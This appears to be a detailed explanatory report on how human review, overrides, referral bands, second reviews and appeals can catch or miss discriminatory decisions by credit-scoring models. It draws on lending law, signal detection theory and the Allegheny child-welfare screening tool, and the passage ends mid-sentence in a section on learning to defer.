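# Human review and override as a safeguard against discriminatory AI decisions in lending and other regulated industries

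## Automated decisions, discrimination and the places where people can intervene

Human review is a safeguard that lets a person examine, change or stop decisions that a computer model would otherwise make alone. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, insurers use them to set premiums, and employers use them to sort job applications. A model can disadvantage people of one race, sex or age group without anyone intending it, so firms in regulated industries often add human review somewhere in the process. How much this protects people depends partly on where in the process the review happens. Lending is a useful example because a loan application passes through distinct steps.

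### From application to decision

Suppose someone applies online for a personal loan, entering their income, their address and the amount they want. The lender adds a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people repay their debts. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up in discussions with banks, lists the usual factors in a credit score: whether the applicant has paid on time, how much of their available credit they use, how long their accounts have been open, what kinds of credit they have, and how many of the accounts are new.

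A model turns these inputs into a score that ranks applicants by their risk of default. FICO and VantageScore, two of the most widely used US scores, run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. Developers fit the model to records of past borrowers, using either logistic regression (a standard formula that weights each input and converts the total into a probability) or machine-learning methods that search for more complicated patterns. Banks' underwriting models stay fixed until developers release a new version, rather than learning from each new case, so everyone who applies between releases faces the same formula and any errors it contains.

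A score becomes a decision only when the lender sets cutoffs. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants at 700 or above, rejects those below 600 and analyses the rest further. If an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk, handles those remaining cases, the scores from 600 to 699 form a referral band, in which cases go to a person instead of being decided by the model. Lenders may also apply fixed rules on top of the score, and they use the score to set prices and credit limits. In another FinRegLab example, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6% and one with a score of 660 pays 6.7%, so an applicant with a low score can be approved but still pay more.

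When a lender turns down an applicant, it then sends a notice. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to state the principal reasons for the refusal. If a credit score played a part, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a list of the key factors that lowered it. For many applicants, this notice will be the only information they get about how the lender decided.

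### How a model without race or sex among its inputs can disadvantage a group

A lender can delete race and sex from the data and still find that its model approves one group far less often than another. One reason is proxy variables, which are inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids decision-makers to hold against people) without naming it. Postcode is a proxy for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different districts, and the length of a credit history is a proxy for age. Machine-learning methods combine inputs automatically, so several weak proxies can together predict someone's group well. The lender cannot remove every input that correlates with group membership, because income and repayment history often do, and without them it would have little left on which to judge risk.

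Disparities between groups can also come from how developers build the model. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms that are often both called the "model". The "trainer" uses past data to produce the "screener", which scores each new applicant. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs available to the trainer and the sample of past cases, and each of these choices can create a disparity. An underwriter reviewing a score sees only the screener's output, months or years after those choices were made.

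The sample of past cases is a particular problem in credit because a refused applicant has no loan to repay, so a lender's own records mainly describe the kinds of people it used to approve. FinRegLab describes a resulting cycle in which communities with less access to credit have lower scores on average, their records go into the training data, and the next model repeats the pattern. About a quarter of US adults hardly appear in the data because they have little or no traditional credit history, and as of 2020 the most common scoring models could not score an estimated 12.5% of adults. Low-income consumers, younger adults and households of color make up a disproportionate share of these people.

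Thin credit records also lead to unequal error rates. When a model has little information about an applicant, its estimate stays close to the average for people with similarly thin records. If that average is below the cutoff, the group's reliable borrowers fall below it too. The lender then refuses a larger share of reliable borrowers in this group than in a group with long credit histories, even though it applies the same formula and cutoff to both.

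Hiding a protected characteristic from a model can make discrimination worse. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, an algorithm with data on race can detect that these students go on to earn better grades than their letters suggest, and can correct for it. Without that data, it will weigh their letters the same as everyone else's. Yet anti-discrimination law is often meant to prevent this use of race.

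Not every gap comes from a fault in the model. Groups may differ in the outcome being predicted, for instance because one of them has had worse schools or lower pay, and an accurate model will reproduce that difference. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat the regulation of discrimination as a problem of attribution, which means finding out which part of the process, or which circumstance outside it, produced the gap. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) similarly distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination. It holds that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because discrimination involves a normative judgement made in context.

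### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the adverse impact ratio

US law has two concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. An underwriter who asks Black applicants but not white applicants for an extra payslip commits it, even without hostility. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes three steps for arguing disparate impact in employment cases. First, the plaintiff produces evidence, usually statistical, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then respond that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even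 then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well. FinRegLab describes a similar traditional test in lending, though US federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since 2025.

The usual measure of a gap in approval rates between groups is the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. A hypothetical lender, used as an example here and in later sections, receives 10,000 applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. For now, its model decides all of them.

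| | Applications | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 4,800 | 3,200 | 60% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 840 | 1,160 | 42% |

The ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Practitioners commonly compare this ratio with 0.8, a benchmark from US employment practice. In 1978, the federal agencies that enforced employment discrimination law issued joint guidelines on hiring tests. Under these guidelines, the agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the invented lender would have to raise group B's approval rate to 48%, which means 120 more approvals.

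The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, according to the *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The document calls it a practical means of keeping the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, and gives cases in which it misleads. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to support any conclusion. Conversely, suppose that a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, which gives a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would count this as adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim report that courts have generally declined to adopt the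 four-fifths test, and conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. The guidelines may not last much longer, because the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, which is subject to review there, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

In the invented case, the sample is large enough that chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the two approval rates. The gap is 18 percentage points, some fourteen times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 1.2 points. The ratio still does not show whether the cause is a proxy, the training data, unequal errors or a real difference in risk.

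Figures of this size occur in real lending data. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, a preprint of July 2026, compared several models on 20,000 anonymized applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. All the models excluded sensitive attributes. The most interpretable one, a logistic regression, had an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for what Alcarva calls the marginalized ethno-socioeconomic subgroup. A neural network, which can represent far more complicated patterns, did worse for that group, with a ratio of 0.58, while it predicted default better. Its AUC was 0.792 against 0.734 for the regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

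Alcarva also reports an "equal-opportunity difference" of −0.165 for the regression. Under the usual definition, this means that among applicants who would repay, the approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower in the marginalized subgroup. This gap is harder to attribute to differences in credit risk than the ratio is, because it compares only applicants who would repay. But the data come from a single lender, and the subgroup combines ethnicity with social position, so the figures do not isolate the effect of either.

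### Where people enter the process

People can act on a lending model before its launch, at each decision, after a complaint, and by watching the totals.

Before launch, developers and the staff who check their work can change the model itself. They can compute the ratio on past applications and test remedies. Alcarva tested two that involve the training step. Reweighing gives some past cases more influence than others, so that group membership and repayment are no longer correlated in the training data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that predicts an applicant's group from the first one's output. It produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, which was still better than the plain regression. Both methods require knowing which group each past applicant belonged to, even if the finished model does not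 use that information. Kleinberg and colleagues think this early stage deserves most of the regulator's attention, because people's biases can enter through the choices they make in building an algorithm. Raghavan and Kim warn that developers who optimize a model for a ratio can game it, and they recommend testing several properties of the model together.

A lender can require a human in the loop for individual decisions, meaning that a person must approve a model's output before it takes effect. This person, the reviewer, sees the output on a case and may accept or change it. A lender could assign a reviewer to all 10,000 applications. If it sets cutoffs at 600 and 700 and sends the cases in between to an underwriter, only applications in that referral band are reviewed, and the rest get an automatic answer. Requiring a person's approval also does not ensure that reviewers think for themselves.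 Some show automation bias, following the machine's output with too little checking.

A person may also review the decision later, if the applicant reads the notice, finds a reason that looks wrong and asks the lender to reconsider. The refusal has already taken effect by then, so this reviewer is not strictly in the loop and can only undo the model's decision. The lender also hears only from applicants who suspect a mistake and complain.

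The remaining position is the human on the loop, who monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. This person does not have to open individual files. At the invented lender, this might be a risk manager who receives the table above every month and can suspend the model, move the cutoff or send more cases to underwriters. An analyst who receives the same table but can only forward it is not on the loop, regardless of the job description.

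An override is a final decision by a person that differs from the one the model's output indicated, such as approving an applicant whose score indicated refusal. A decision in the referral band is not an override unless the system recommended an answer and the underwriter departed from it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that overrides bring back the ambiguity of human judgement, since people may not know their own reasons, but that anyone with proper records can see exactly where a person overrode the algorithm.

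Overrides can therefore make the lender's final ratio differ from the model's. The EEOC's questions and answers start with the combined result of all the steps in a selection process, and FinRegLab likewise cautions that testing a scoring model in isolation misses the effect of other steps that limit or override it. In the invented case, suppose that reviewers re-examine all the refusals and reverse one in ten in each group. That adds 320 approvals in group A and 116 in group B. The approval rates rise to 64% and 47.8%, but the ratio rises only from 0.70 to about 0.75, even though more than 400 additional people get a loan. If the reviewers had instead reversed 120 refusals in group B and none in group A, the ratio would have reached 0.80. But reconsidering refusals because the applicants belonged to group B would be disparate treatment.

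## What a reviewer can and cannot detect in a single case

An underwriter reviewing a single refused application has the model's score, the data behind it, perhaps a list of reasons, and whatever the applicant has submitted. Some faults in the decision are obvious from this material, but it contains no evidence of others.

### Errors that show in one file

A reviewer can catch an error when other available information, often a second document, contradicts the model's output. If the credit report still lists a debt that the applicant cleared last spring, the creditor's settlement letter shows that the entry is out of date. If the report lists a mortgage that began when the applicant was eleven, the credit bureau has probably merged the records of two people with the same name. A model that reads income only from a salary field will treat a self-employed plasterer as having almost none, but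 the bank statements will show regular payments from customers.

A reviewer can sometimes tell from the stated reasons that a refusal is wrong. A refusal for "too many recent accounts" makes no sense if the credit report lists only one card, opened in 2015. If the reasons include marital status, a reviewer who knows that US law forbids lenders to hold it against anyone needs no further evidence about the applicant.

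In each of these cases, the reviewer has found an error, which may or may not be part of a pattern of discrimination. Merged records could be more common among people with widely shared surnames, and so among some ethnic groups, but a reviewer cannot tell that from one merged record. The reviewer can correct the decision for this applicant without learning whether the same fault affects one group more than another.

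### Errors that do not

The weight of a proxy variable is much harder to see. A file might contain the applicant's postcode and her score of 592, but not that the postcode alone lowered the score by 15 points. A breakdown of the score would show the deduction, but the reviewer would still need repayment data on thousands of other people to tell whether it reflects a real difference in defaults or only the ethnic make-up of the district.

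A cutoff can also disadvantage one group more than others without any single file looking wrong. Suppose the lender raises its cutoff from 600 to 620, and group B's scores cluster just above 600. The model now refuses an applicant with a score of 610, as the policy requires, and her file doesn't show how many others the change has excluded.

A reviewer cannot detect unequal error rates in a single case. When a lender refuses someone with a thin credit record, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid, and a reliable borrower and a future defaulter can have identical files. Only the outcomes of loans to many similar people can indicate that the model misjudges one group more often.

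Some disparities are visible only across many cases. The invented lender approved 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B, yet each of its 1,160 refusals in group B could have a defensible reason. A few dozen files are too few for a reviewer to tell such a gap from chance, and the reviewer may not know which applicants belong to which group. Comparing two files would be enough to detect unequal treatment of two similar applicants, but if the lender assigns cases at random, the same reviewer will rarely get both.

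In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers who see many cases eventually notice a pattern of errors. The 48 participants, most of them physicians and the rest final-year medical students, each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The AI's actual accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%.

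Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, so they still rejected many of the wrong answers. Yet only 12.5% reported afterwards that the AI had deteriorated, and 37.5% did so when asked directly. This was a laboratory task in which participants made an isolated judgement without examining a patient. But most of them missed the decline even though the AI ended up wrong every time, a much more obvious fault than a gap in approval rates. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, using tools that track subgroups, are more likely to spot such problems than a physician under time pressure.

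### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Even when errors are visible in a case, a reviewer may miss some of them and may also object to sound decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is the ability to tell erroneous outputs from sound ones. Response bias, which does not mean prejudice here, is the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. A reviewer who objects at the slightest doubt and one who objects only when certain have different response biases, but they may have the same sensitivity.

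Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants, and 20 of the refusals are wrongful. A reviewer examines them all, catches 60% of the wrongful ones, and mistakenly objects to 10% of the rest. The reviewer makes 12 correct overrides and 98 mistaken ones, and eight people remain wrongly refused. Only about one override in nine is correct, although the reviewer is six times as likely to object to a wrongful refusal as to a sound one. This happens because there are 49 sound refusals for every wrongful one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more mistaken overrides than correct ones.

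*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas. If H is the share of errors caught and F the share of sound cases wrongly challenged, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. d′ measures sensitivity and is zero for someone who objects at random, while c measures reluctance to object. For the reviewer above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. Changing either d′ or c while holding the other fixed gives the rest of this table.

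| Reviewer | d′ | c | Wrongful refusals overturned (of 20) | Sound refusals overturned (of 980) | Share of overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.53 | 0.51 | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| More sensitive | 2.71 | 0.51 | 16 | 30 | 35% |
| Readier to object | 1.53 | −0.07 | 16 | 239 | 6% |
| More reluctant | 1.53 | 1.29 | 6 | 19 | 24% |

Reviewers with greater sensitivity, perhaps because they have better documents or more time, correct four more wrongful refusals and make two-thirds fewer mistaken overrides. If a lender only urges its staff to challenge the model more often, they can correct the same four refusals but will make 141 more mistaken overrides. If it urges them to challenge the model less often, their overrides look better because a larger share are correct, but 14 of the 20 wrongful refusals stand.

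The theory sets the reviewer's threshold for objecting as a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence in the file would be if the refusal were wrongful than if it were sound. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should object only when the ratio exceeds 49, the number of sound refusals per wrongful one. The reviewer in the example objects at about 2.2, which is the best policy only if missing a wrongful refusal is about 22 times as bad as overturning a sound one. The formula does not determine that figure, which depends on how one weighs an unjust refusal against a loan that the borrower may be unable to repay.

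Ordinary performance measures do not show this. A reviewer who approves every refusal unread is right in 980 of the 1,000 cases, or 98%. The reviewer who rescues 12 wrongly refused applicants is right in 89%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies of AI-assisted decisions usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, neither of which shows whether the system's design has shifted people's threshold for accepting evidence.

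Measuring sensitivity directly is slow when errors are rare. At the rates in the example, a reviewer who handles 50 refusals a month will see about one wrongful refusal, and so will catch either all of the month's errors or none. Either result makes d′ infinite. Statisticians avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, but one case still gives too little information to estimate sensitivity. A lender would have to pool many months of reviews or insert test files with known errors.

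### When there is no agreed right answer

The example assumed that somebody knows which 20 refusals are wrongful. This is reasonable for a merged credit record, because the reviewer can establish who owes the debts. Unfairness is harder to judge, and Langer and colleagues accept that applying their framework to it requires choosing a standard first.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews, whose provider tests fairness with the four-fifths benchmark. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75, so the output fails the test. One more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and the person overseeing the system may still conclude that the selection was fair. The provider's test doesn't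 settle the legal question either. The paper points out that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistical thresholds than on context and judicial intuition. The provider, the employer and a court could each judge the same overseer against a different "true" answer.

Whether a reviewer is right to object to a single loan decision can depend on the definition of fairness. For example, an applicant from group B with little credit history might score 595 where the cutoff is 600. If fairness means giving applicants with equal scores the same decision, the refusal is sound and an objection is a false alarm. If it means giving reliable borrowers in both groups an equal chance of approval, the cutoff may be at fault, and the same objection could count as a correct detection. The reviewer's measured sensitivity would change with the definition, even if the reviewer did nothing differently.

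Training cannot remove this difficulty, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that no system can satisfy all of them at once, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement for human oversight could pass as compliant. A lender can at least decide in advance what its reviewers should treat as wrongful and measure them against that definition. This tests whether reviewers apply the lender's standard, but not whether the standard is right.

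### Evidence from Allegheny County

Research on whether people catch a model's errors is mostly discouraging. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. The best evidence that people can catch errors is also several years old and comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

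Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls to report that a child may be at risk, the tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home or that someone will report the child again. A call worker and a supervisor then decide whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending an investigator. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the system labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and only a supervisor can approve not investigating it.

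For more than a year, a technical fault fed wrong values into the live tool, often zeros in place of real counts, and workers saw some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 calls between August 2016 and December 2017. The fault had exposed experienced staff to errors in real cases without their knowledge, which researchers could not ethically have arranged.

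The workers often resisted scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, the agency opened a case for services for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range. The workers therefore seem to have recognized real need rather than disagreed with the scores at random.

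Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, a fairly small difference. At lower displayed scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that workers noticed overstated risk.

A reviewer can detect a wrongly recorded zero in a single file if they have another source of information. Allegheny's workers heard the caller's account and could also open the county's records, where the correct family history was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the additional information and the earlier experience probably both helped, but their study looked back at past decisions and could not test the two causes separately. An underwriter who sees only the credit report that the model used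 is much less able to detect such an error.

### Racial disparities in the same county

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether Allegheny's workers also reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. They compared the workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool scored 15 or higher. The rule would have led to investigations for 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who had the tool's help, investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

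The county then supplied corrected data, and the team repeated the analysis. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 with workers. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

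The narrower gap does not prove that workers could identify the unfair scores. In the first analysis, 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children scored 15 or more but were not investigated. But a much larger share of Black children had such scores. Of the children the rule would have screened in, workers left out about 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. Disagreement at similar rates in both groups narrows a gap even if workers cannot tell which scores are unfair, just as reversing one refusal in ten raised the invented lender's ratio from 0.70 to about 0.75. The analysis also used the recalculated scores, so some apparent disagreements were with scores the workers had never seen.

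Observing the workers gives better evidence that they used relevant knowledge. In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. One worker correctly predicted a very high score for a family with a long history of reports and more than fifty uses of public mental health services. The score was 20, but the worker saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Another worker had a low-scoring case in which a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. There had been a similar report before, and the worker decided to screen the case in. Workers also described anonymous callers who repeated an allegation that the agency had just investigated and dismissed, after which the tool again rated the family as high risk.

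Most of them, six workers and three supervisors, also said the tool scored families too high if they relied on public services and too low if they did not, because a family that pays for a private therapist leaves no county record. Workers could suspect this problem because they knew how the data arise, which no single file shows, but they could not have measured it. Their suspicion may have been partly wrong. The county reported that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had. One supervisor replied that other records associated with poverty, such as those from public mental health care, could still push scores up. Reading case files could not have shown either side how much these proxies affected scores.

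Five workers said they considered a family's race to compensate for biased reporting by outsiders. An underwriter who adjusted individual decisions this way would risk committing disparate treatment.

Later research has examined how the score affects disparities in workers' own decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with a tool acting alone "purely theoretical", since the county never intended to use it that way. Using referrals from 2010 to 2020, they compared the Black–white gap before and after the tool was introduced. Without it, workers had been 11 percentage points more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk cases, where the system's default leaves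 workers the least discretion. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped develop the tool, so independent replication would be valuable. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, access to a risk score also reduced racial disproportionality in investigations among low-risk children.

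These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a model acting alone can produce a wider gap than the people who use it, and those people can still have a narrower gap with its help than they had without it. The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues used, which cover only 2015 to 2018, the gap fell from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after it. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate a much larger fall.

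## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

Allegheny's call workers considered every referral, whatever score the tool gave it. Lenders automate decisions partly to avoid the cost of reviewing every application, so their underwriters see only some of them and cannot correct errors in the rest.

### Referral bands, flags, samples and appeals

A referral band, such as the one from 600 to 699, selects files by score. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) collects statements on this practice from lenders, researchers and advocates. In it, the economist Stanley Longhofer describes mortgage underwriting as sorting applications into Yes, No and Maybe. For the Maybes, the underwriter looks for circumstances the standards leave out, such as missed payments during an illness from which the applicant has recovered. He adds that lower-income and minority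 households more often have such irregular applications, so they have the most to gain from a careful reading.

The review band misses people with large errors in their files. If a credit bureau merges two people's records and the score drops from 720 to 640, an underwriter will see the file, but if it drops to 540, the lender refuses the applicant automatically. Longhofer thought the No group was small because people with hopeless applications rarely completed the mortgage process. That reasoning is less reassuring for online loans, where an applicant can finish the form in minutes.

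A lender can also write rules that send a file to a human reviewer whatever its score, for instance when the stated income doesn't match the bank statements or when the file lacks something the model needs. Such a rule could help the applicant at 540, but only if somebody foresaw the fault and wrote a rule for it. These rules can also flag one group more often than another. For example, a rule that flags any file with two different surnames will flag many women who changed their name when they married.

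Random sampling selects decisions for review without relying on the score or on anyone predicting where errors will occur. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, another contributor to the collection, describes it as a form of quality assurance in which staff test a sample of transactions, calculate the defect rate and report it to management, which then corrects the process. This gives the lender an estimate of its error rate but helps few of the people affected. The invented lender refuses 4,360 applicants. If 2% of those refusals are wrongful, 87 people are wrongly refused, and a random sample of 87 refusals will include about two of them. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 and would estimate the error rate with a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. The estimate would still cover only errors that a reviewer can recognize in a file.

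An appeal reaches a person only if the applicant starts it. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of nonprofits and public agencies, wrote in the same collection that mistakes in credit reports become a significant barrier for people who lack the resources to discover them, understand why they matter and correct them. An applicant can drop out at any of these points, and small differences between groups at each point compound. Suppose half of group A's refused applicants notice something wrong, 40% of those know they can ask for a review, and 40% of those persist. Then 8% appeal. If the shares in group B are 40%, 30% and 25%, only 3% appeal.

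Appeals also miss people whose refusal looks correct. Someone whose postcode lowered their credit score by 15 points will find nothing in the notice to dispute. A lender can't judge its other refusals by the appeals it receives, because people who can prove a mistake, for example with a settlement letter, are more likely to complain than people who only suspect something is wrong.

### The arithmetic of second review

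In a second review, a person reconsiders applications that the model or a first reviewer has refused. LaCour-Little says the purpose is to find compensating factors that the score does not capture and decide whether they outweigh the bad score. Stein complained that existing programmes could seem "more theoretical than real" and merely affirmed the first decision.

The effect on approvals depends on three quantities. Let a be a group's approval rate before the review, r the share of its refusals that reviewers examine, and u the share of those that they overturn. The new approval rate is

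a′ = a + (1 − a)·r·u.

Here 1 − a is the share of applicants refused, and r·u is the share of refusals that turn into approvals. The table applies the formula to the invented lender, whose reviewers examine a quarter of the refusals in each group.

| | Overturned, A | Overturned, B | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | – | – | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
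| Equal overturn rates | 20% | 20% | 62% | 44.9% | 0.72 |
| Enough to reach 0.80 | 20% | 52% | 62% | 49.5% | 0.80 |
| Reviewers favour group A | 32% | 10% | 63.2% | 43.5% | 0.69 |

If underwriters overturn refusals at the same rate in both groups, they read 1,090 files and approve 218 more people, but the ratio barely changes. To raise it to 0.80, they would have to overturn about 13% of all refusals in group B and 5% in group A. That difference would be justified if the model had refused more good borrowers in group B, as it may when credit records are thin, and if the reviewers could recognize them. To reach 0.80 with the same overturn rate in both groups, they would have to reverse 23% of all refusals, or about 1,000 decisions. LaCour-Little suggests that a high override rate may mean the score needs to be redeveloped.

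The last row could occur even if no reviewer is hostile to group B. Reviewers might look for savings, steady employment or a relative who will guarantee the loan, and group A's applicants might have these more often. The reviewers would then overturn 32% of the group A refusals they read and 10% of those from group B, so a programme meant to help refused applicants would lower the ratio. US supervisors have warned that second reviews without consistent guidelines can produce unlawful disparities.

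The ratio is a poor test of whether reviewers treat the groups alike. Because group B starts with fewer approvals and more refusals, each percentage point of overturned refusals raises its approvals proportionally more. The ratio falls only if reviewers overturn group B's refusals less than about 48% as often as group A's. If they overturned 20% of group A's refusals and 12% of group B's, the ratio would still rise slightly, to 0.71. A lender has to compare overturn rates for applicants with similar files to find out whether its second review is even-handed.

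The same formula works for appeals, with r as the share of refused applicants who appeal. If 8% appeal in group A and 3% in group B, and reviewers grant 40% of the appeals from each group, the ratio falls from 0.700 to 0.697. It falls even though reviewers treat both groups equally, because a smaller share of refused applicants in group B appeal.

A lender could instead change r. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's collection that a committee at the bank met weekly to review every mortgage refusal of a minority applicant. At the invented lender, group B would reach a ratio of 0.80 if reviewers reversed 120 of its refusals, or about one in ten. Fifth Third said it refused African American applicants in its home market at a rate 25% below the aggregate for mortgage lenders, but it also credited sales targets, training and audits, so the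 figure does not isolate the committee's effect. Choosing files for review by race is hard to reconcile with the ban on disparate treatment.

### Models that select the cases

Some researchers have tried to make the choice of cases part of the model. Faisal Kamiran and colleagues proposed an early method, reject-option classification, in 2012, and the open-source bias-reduction toolkit AIF360 implements it as *RejectOptionClassification*. Despite its name, the method involves no human reviewer. The model estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and the developer marks a band around the cutoff, where the model is least certain. Inside the band, the program approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the advantaged group. Outside it, the model's decisions stand. With a cutoff of 0.50 and a band from 0.45 to 0.55, an applicant from the disadvantaged group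 with a probability of 0.46 gets the loan, and one from the advantaged group with 0.54 does not.

By default, AIF360 tries 100 cutoffs and 50 band widths to find a combination that keeps the groups' approval rates within five percentage points of each other. Alcarva tested this method, among other remedies, on the Southern European lender's applications in 2026. The method needs no retraining, but it decides borderline cases by group membership, which in US lending would be disparate treatment on its face.

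In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. Lowering its coverage, the share of cases it answers, usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that the benefit can go mostly to groups the model already served well.

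Researchers used five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts to test models that can abstain from a decision. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, they cut the share of cases the model decided from 100% to 50%. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 65% to 75%, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On another task, recognizing hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

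This happens because a model can be confidently wrong. In the X-ray data, many patients with fluid around the lungs already had a chest tube, and a model could learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It would then classify a patient without a tube as healthy with high confidence. Abstention removes the cases near the threshold but leaves these errors in place, so they make up a larger share of what remains. A credit model that has learned a misleading proxy could make the same kind of mistake, and a referral band would not send that case to a reviewer. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention helped all the groups. That training requires data on group membership. None of the five datasets in their study concerned credit.

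Confidence is also a poor guide to who should decide, because the reviewer may be even worse at the same case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore made the reviewer's errors part of the model's training, a method they call learning to defer. For each past case i, let yᵢ be the true outcome, mᵢ the model's prediction and dᵢ the reviewer's decision. A switch sᵢ is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides. Training searches for the predictions and switches that minimize

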